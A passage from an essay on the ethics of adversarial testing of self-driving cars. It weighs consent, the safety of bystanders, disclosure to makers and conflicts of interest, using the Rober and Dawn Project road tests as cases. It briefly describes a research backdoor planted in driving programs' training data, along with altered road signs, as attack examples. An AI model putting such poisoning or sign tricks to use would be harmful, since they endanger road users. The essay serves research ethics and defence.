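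| The tester has permission, or a defensible substitute | Consent, for the people at risk; resistance denies the maker a veto | Yes from the people at risk, no from the maker |
| The test keeps bystanders out | Consent | Yes, unless the risk is as small as those of everyday life or an accountable public body has approved it |
| The tester can stop the test | Consent | Yes, if somebody might get in |
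| The tester tells those who can repair the flaw | Defence: without a repair, the attack prevents little | Yes, if anyone can act on it; the timing is a matter of degree |
| The tester publishes only what defenders need | Defence and consent: publication can enable attacks on the road | A matter of degree |
| The tester answers to someone independent | Resistance and consent: testers should not decide alone what risks others bear | Yes, if the test puts others at risk |

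The answers in the last column come from looking for cases where a condition seems to forbid something harmless or allow something wrong.

### A good question and a safe way to answer it

A question is worth answering if some possible result would change what somebody does. For example, a carmaker that asks whether a pattern makes its cars brake will have its engineers work on the problem if the answer is yes. A test that endangers nobody doesn't need such a question. A student who repeats the 2018 stop-sign experiment on a laptop for practice does nothing wrong, even though she knows roughly how it will come out and no result would change what anyone does.

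Testers should have to choose the safest method only from those that would give the same answer. A simulator is always safer than a closed site, so a literal demand for the safest method would keep all testing in the simulator, and a carmaker would not learn what real sunlight does to a real camera.

Testers can answer many questions in simulation. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) describes a simulation, built on recorded traffic, in which one program steers other vehicles into manoeuvres that make a simulated car fail. The car's program learns to cope with these manoeuvres, and the attacking program then searches for new weaknesses. The attacks target driving decisions rather than perception, but they have a moral advantage that a perception test could copy: every successful attack immediately helps to repair the car.

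When only volunteers are at risk, a team may weigh the cost of a safety measure against the risk it removes. For example, shipping the car to a better track abroad might halve a test driver's small chance of a bruised shoulder, but a driver who understands the risk can reasonably decide that this isn't worth the trouble. The team may not save money by exposing strangers to risk. If it can't afford a closed site that would give the same answer as a busy street, it should forgo the test rather than run it on the street.

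### Whose permission counts

A legitimate test can't require the carmaker's permission, since independent crash-testers do without it. People who defend resistance can add the political argument that a company able to forbid tests of its cars would allow only the tests it expected them to pass.

Lawful possession of the car is usually enough, although a lender may have agreed only to a particular use. The Austin Chronicle reports that in 2025 a campaign group called the Dawn Project borrowed a Model Y through Tesla's 48-hour test-drive offer and let it run into child-sized dummies. Tesla presumably did not intend the offer for that use, but this objection concerns property, and the group could settle it by paying for the damage.

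The permission of the people at risk matters much more, but sometimes even that isn't enough. In August 2022, some Tesla fans drove towards real children to try to refute an earlier film of a Tesla hitting a dummy. YouTube took down a video by Omar Qazi, a Tesla advocate and shareholder, according to Popular Science's *YouTube removes video of Tesla superfan testing autopilot safety on a child*. A parent's permission would not have made such a test acceptable, because a young child can't judge the risk and the testers could have answered the same question with a dummy.

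NHTSA responded that "no one should risk their life, or the life of anyone else" to test a car. Bloomberg's *Don't Use Your Kids to Test Tesla's Safety Features, NHTSA Warns* (2022) reports that the agency also told consumers never to create their own test scenarios. This is sensible advice for the general public, but it would go too far as a moral rule because it would also forbid a competent owner to drive at a cardboard box on private land.

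### Keeping people out and stopping in time

Testers may wrongly believe they have excluded the public. A team might assume that a gate is locked, or that nobody on the next street can see a projected pattern, so somebody has to check such assumptions before the test begins.

The tester needs to be able to stop the car quickly on any street that a pedestrian could enter, in case the first protection fails. At 25 miles per hour, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard travels about 26 metres before stopping. Crash testers cannot stop a car in the last metre before the barrier, but they do not need to, because its only occupants are dummies.

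A driver testing whether a car will hit a child-sized dummy has decided in advance not to brake for something that looks like a child, and a real child who ran out after the dummy would look much the same. A second person who can see the road clearly and signal the driver would help, but closing the road would help more.

### Telling the maker and telling the world

In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) tampered with the data used to train simulated driving programs. They taught a program to drive normally until other cars made a particular manoeuvre, such as two of them overtaking it at once, and then to do something dangerous, such as suddenly turning left. No company's car had this flaw, so there was no maker to notify, and the experiment put nobody at risk. The only ethical doubt is whether publishing the method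 could help an attacker. The paper is of little use to a vandal, who would first have to get at a company's training data, perhaps by working for a firm that labels it, and it gives carmakers a reason to check their suppliers.

If a real product has the flaw, the testers should tell someone who can act on it. That is normally the maker, but regulators and drivers may still be able to act if the maker can't or won't fix it. How long to wait before publishing depends on the case. Researchers interviewed by Hantke and colleagues said they sometimes had to depart from the usual rules, for example because a company had broken an earlier agreement about publication dates or because hardware takes a long time to redesign.

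A rule that testers may publish only what defenders need can't be strict, because attackers often need the same things, such as the photograph of the taped speed limit sign.

Withholding information can also protect manufacturers rather than the public. Wang and colleagues did not identify the cars on the parking-structure roof, partly because they had agreed to keep this secret when they disclosed their results to the manufacturers. The agreement spared one manufacturer some embarrassment. Such an agreement would be easier to defend if it expired on a fixed date or once the manufacturer had repaired the cars.

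### How far anyone enforces the conditions

A hobbyist who tests her own car on her own land, with nobody else around, doesn't need a supervisor. Once a test puts other people at risk, somebody with no interest in the result should be able to say no, because the person estimating the danger also wants the result. For academics, this job falls mainly to university review boards and the conferences that publish their work.

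In *Ethics in Computer Security Research*, Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) examined all 1,154 papers published in 2024 at the four leading security conferences and found no discussion of ethics in 839 of them, or 73%. That share is less worrying than it sounds, because most of the 839 were theoretical, proposed better designs or presented ways to detect flaws, and did not report a specific vulnerability or study people.

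More worryingly, papers that didn't involve human subjects seldom discussed ethics. Only 213 of those 1,038 papers did (about 21%), compared with 102 of the 116 that involved human subjects (88%). An experiment on a robotaxi in traffic normally has no human subjects in the official sense, so it falls into the first group, even though it could injure the driver behind.

Authors mentioned disclosure in 257 papers, more often than most other ethical matters. In 159 papers, they weighed risks against benefits or described how they limited the risks. These counts leave out unpublished decisions. Several of the 24 researchers Sri Ramulu's team interviewed had dropped ideas because they could find no ethical way to carry them out. The counts may also make some papers' research look more ethical than it was, since reviewers have to rely on what authors tell them. One interviewee said of reviewing,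 "I don't think you can determine if the research was done ethically."

USENIX Security, one of the four conferences, tried to change authors' habits by requiring an ethics section in every paper submitted for 2025. Hantke and colleagues report that it rejected over 20% of papers in the first cycle, mainly because the section was missing. They interviewed 20 researchers, half of them senior, about this and other measures, and more than half said that writing such sections helped them reflect. One said, "I thought more about ethics than I did for any other conference."

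Others worried that researchers would write the section only to satisfy the requirement. Two junior researchers described copying the wording from other papers or having a language model write it. A senior researcher compared strict enforcement to complicated password rules, which lead people to choose weaker passwords and reuse them. The comparison is good because a conference can check that the section exists more easily than it can check whether anybody thought about it. With only 20 interviews, the study can't show how common the copying is.

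The conferences' ethics committees also see a paper only after the research is finished, so they can recommend against publishing a dangerous street test but can't prevent the test itself. Some junior interviewees wanted advice at the planning stage. Senior ones doubted that committees had the time, and two recalled an advice service that had closed because hardly anybody used it. Rejection isn't a reliable sanction either. One interviewee had seen one leading conference reject a paper on ethical grounds and another accept it.

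For road tests, a conference could ask who could have entered the test area, what would have happened to them, and who was able to stop the test. These questions would be harder to answer with copied text than a general request to discuss ethics. University safety officers could ask the same questions before the test, when the answers can still change the plan.

Carmakers, YouTubers and campaigners don't face even these checks unless they want to publish at an academic conference. A researcher with industry experience told Sri Ramulu's team that academia tends to be "overly cautious" and industry "dramatically under-cautious". That is one person's impression, but people outside both academia and the car companies ran two of the best-known recent road tests.

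### A painted wall

In March 2025 Mark Rober, a YouTuber and former NASA engineer, drove a Tesla Model Y at a styrofoam wall painted to look like the road ahead. The car, which was using Autopilot, went through the wall at 40 miles per hour, according to Popular Science's *Man tests if Tesla on Autopilot will slam through foam wall*. A Lexus prototype with lidar stopped in front of the wall. It also stopped in rain and fog for a mannequin that the Tesla had trouble detecting.

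Press accounts of the stunt mention nobody near the wall except the filmmakers. If the area was clear, the test wronged no bystander, and its weaknesses are scientific. Rober called the film "Can you fool a self-driving car", but Hawkins (2025), in *Mark Rober's Tesla video was more than a little weird*, points out that neither car was self-driving. The two cars differed in software as well as sensors, so Rober would have had to test the Lexus again with its lidar switched off to find out how much the lidar contributed.

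Viewers noticed that Autopilot came on at 39 miles per hour in the film but at 42 in the unedited footage Rober released later, which suggests more than one take. Hawkins finds this unremarkable in a YouTube video, but it would matter if the takes had different results. If a car fails to stop in one run out of five, a tester who makes ten runs has an 89% chance of filming at least one crash, and viewers couldn't tell that film from one of a car that crashes every time. Nothing suggests that Rober left out runs in which the Tesla stopped, but he could have removed the doubt by saying how many runs there were.

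### A child-sized dummy

On 12 June 2025, ten days before Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, the Dawn Project and its local allies parked a school bus on a quiet street near a park. A Model Y approached in the other lane and sped up to 25 miles per hour. The bus driver switched on the red lights and extended the stop sign, and a volunteer put a child-sized mannequin in the car's path, according to Streetsblog USA's *Are Tesla’s First Robotaxis Safe For U.S. Roads?* (2025). The group reported that the car passed the bus and hit the mannequin in all eight runs.

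Eight failures out of eight are fairly strong evidence about this car in this situation. A car that failed only two times in three would fail eight times in a row about 4% of the time. The test also addressed a real danger, because children cross the road to reach school buses. Autobody News' *Group Calls for Tesla Full Self-Driving Software Ban After Failed Safety Tests* reports that the demonstration recreated a crash in North Carolina in which a Tesla had hit a child. It was not strictly an adversarial attack, because a mannequin in the road is a fair stand-in for a child and not a trick. That makes it a stronger safety test, since its importance doesn't depend on whether anybody would want to fool the car.

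The result is weaker evidence about robotaxis. The Dawn Project's press release (2025) identified the software as version 13.2.9 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving. Despite its name, the software is a driver-assistance system, and an attentive driver should have braked for the bus. Tesla's robotaxis may have been running different software.

The choice of place is harder to defend. The Austin Chronicle reports that between runs, the car drove itself around the neighbouring streets while the group's coordinator sat behind the wheel without touching the controls. Futurism's *F*** Them Kids* places the demonstration on public roads, and neither the Chronicle nor Streetsblog USA mentions a street closure. The campaigners let the software drive around a neighbourhood with a park even though they were convinced it would run over a child. But Tesla owners use the same software on similar streets every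 day, and a driver who is ready to brake adds little to that risk. The added danger was greatest near the mannequin, where the driver had decided not to brake.

The group also knew of a safer way to test. In June 2022 it had hired a raceway in California, where a professional test driver let a Tesla drive at a stationary mannequin (IoT World Today, 2022). Tesla's lawyers objected that the tests "misuse and misrepresent" its technology (Fortune, 2022). The campaigners could therefore argue that only a test on an ordinary street would convince people, but a street that the city had closed for the morning would have served that purpose equally well.

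They may have doubted that officials would help. Texas had barred its cities from regulating self-driving cars in 2017, and a spokesperson for the state's motor vehicle department told Streetsblog USA that it had no direct authority over how the cars operated. These limits are a good reason to take the evidence to the public, and they support the complaint that residents had no say, but they don't justify running the test where a resident's child might wander into it.

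### Testers with something to gain

Luminar, a lidar maker that has since gone bankrupt, lent Rober the Lexus. On the first trading day after the film came out, Luminar's shares rose 27% and Tesla's fell 4.8%, according to Transport Topics' *Luminar Stock Jumps as Viral Video Backs Its Tech Over Tesla*. Rober acknowledged the loan and said the company had not paid him. Hawkins notes that Luminar promoted the film on its website and then took it down.

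The Dawn Project's founder, Dan O'Dowd, runs Green Hills Software, which Gizmodo said may have a competitive interest in undermining Tesla. During the 2022 tests, he was also running for the US Senate on a promise to get Tesla's software banned. His allies in Austin had political aims, and one of their leaders told the Chronicle that Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, were "bad for our country".

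Tesla's defenders have interests as well. Qazi owned its shares, and the company has more to lose from a failed test than anybody. Academics need striking results to publish. Disqualifying everyone with an interest would leave hardly anyone to test these cars, and O'Dowd's motives don't change what the Model Y did to the mannequin. A hostile tester's strong motive to look for failures is even an advantage, because people who invent defences tend to attack them too gently, and people who build cars probably test them too gently as well.

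A conflict of interest matters because it tempts the tester to distort the test, for example by choosing an unfair scenario or leaving out the runs in which the car stopped. Money is especially likely to interfere with disclosure, because somebody who owns a rival's shares profits from a sudden public failure but gains nothing from a private report that leads to a quiet repair. Such a tester should tell the maker first and let someone with no stake in the result see the footage of every run. Disclosing who lent the equipment is a good start, but viewers still won't know which runs the tester left out.

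A carmaker testing its own cars has the opposite temptation, to stop looking too soon or to call a failure unimportant. It may not be reasonable to demand that the company publish the footage, since that could show attackers what works. The company could instead let an outside auditor choose some of the attacks and report the results to the regulator.

### Applying the conditions

The three positions agree about more of these cases than their general disagreement would suggest.

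| Case | Defence requires attack | No one at risk without agreeing | Fooling machines as resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation study | Justified: it finds weaknesses and can help repair them at once | Justified: only publication could endanger anyone | No objection, though residents still get no say about the cars |
| Parking-roof test of commercial cars | Justified: it tested cars on sale, and the makers heard the results | Justified: the roof was empty and the signs were hidden from public roads | Justified without the makers' permission, but owners should learn which cars failed |
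| Maker's own closed-site test | Justified if the maker tries hard and repairs what it finds | Justified if everyone on the site agreed and was free to refuse | Not enough: the company is judging itself and may keep the results secret |
| Rober's painted wall | Partly justified: the failure was real, but the comparison doesn't isolate the lidar | Justified if the area was clear | Justified as public criticism, if viewers know who lent the car |
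| Dawn Project, raceway, 2022 | Justified: a good question on a closed site | Justified: a professional driver and no public road | Justified: campaigners may test a product they oppose |
| Dawn Project, Austin street, 2025 | Good question, wrong place: a closed street would have shown the same | Not justified unless the street was closed | The protest was open and well timed, but it still had to protect people nearby |
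| Altered sign left on a public road | Not justified: nobody is there to record a result or report it | Not justified: every passing driver is a bystander | Not justified: it endangers strangers and carries no message |

The positions differ most clearly over a manufacturer's tests of its own cars. Testing on a closed site satisfies people who worry about bystanders, and fixing the flaws it finds satisfies people who want the cars to improve. Neither satisfies a resident who objects to the company deciding in private whether its cars are safe enough for her street. Her objection is a reason for someone outside the company to see the results, but it doesn't make the test wrong, because she is better off if the company runs it.

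The altered sign is unacceptable under all three positions, even if a careful researcher put it up and meant to come back. The team on the dead-end street showed its patch for ten minutes, with a colleague ready to pull it off. If the team had accidentally left it up for a week, about a thousand times as many cars would have passed it, with nobody to intervene. A hidden camera would let a tester learn something from those cars, but it would not protect the people in them. Testers who use altered signs should count them before leaving and tell the road authority at once if one is missing, even if that is embarrassing.
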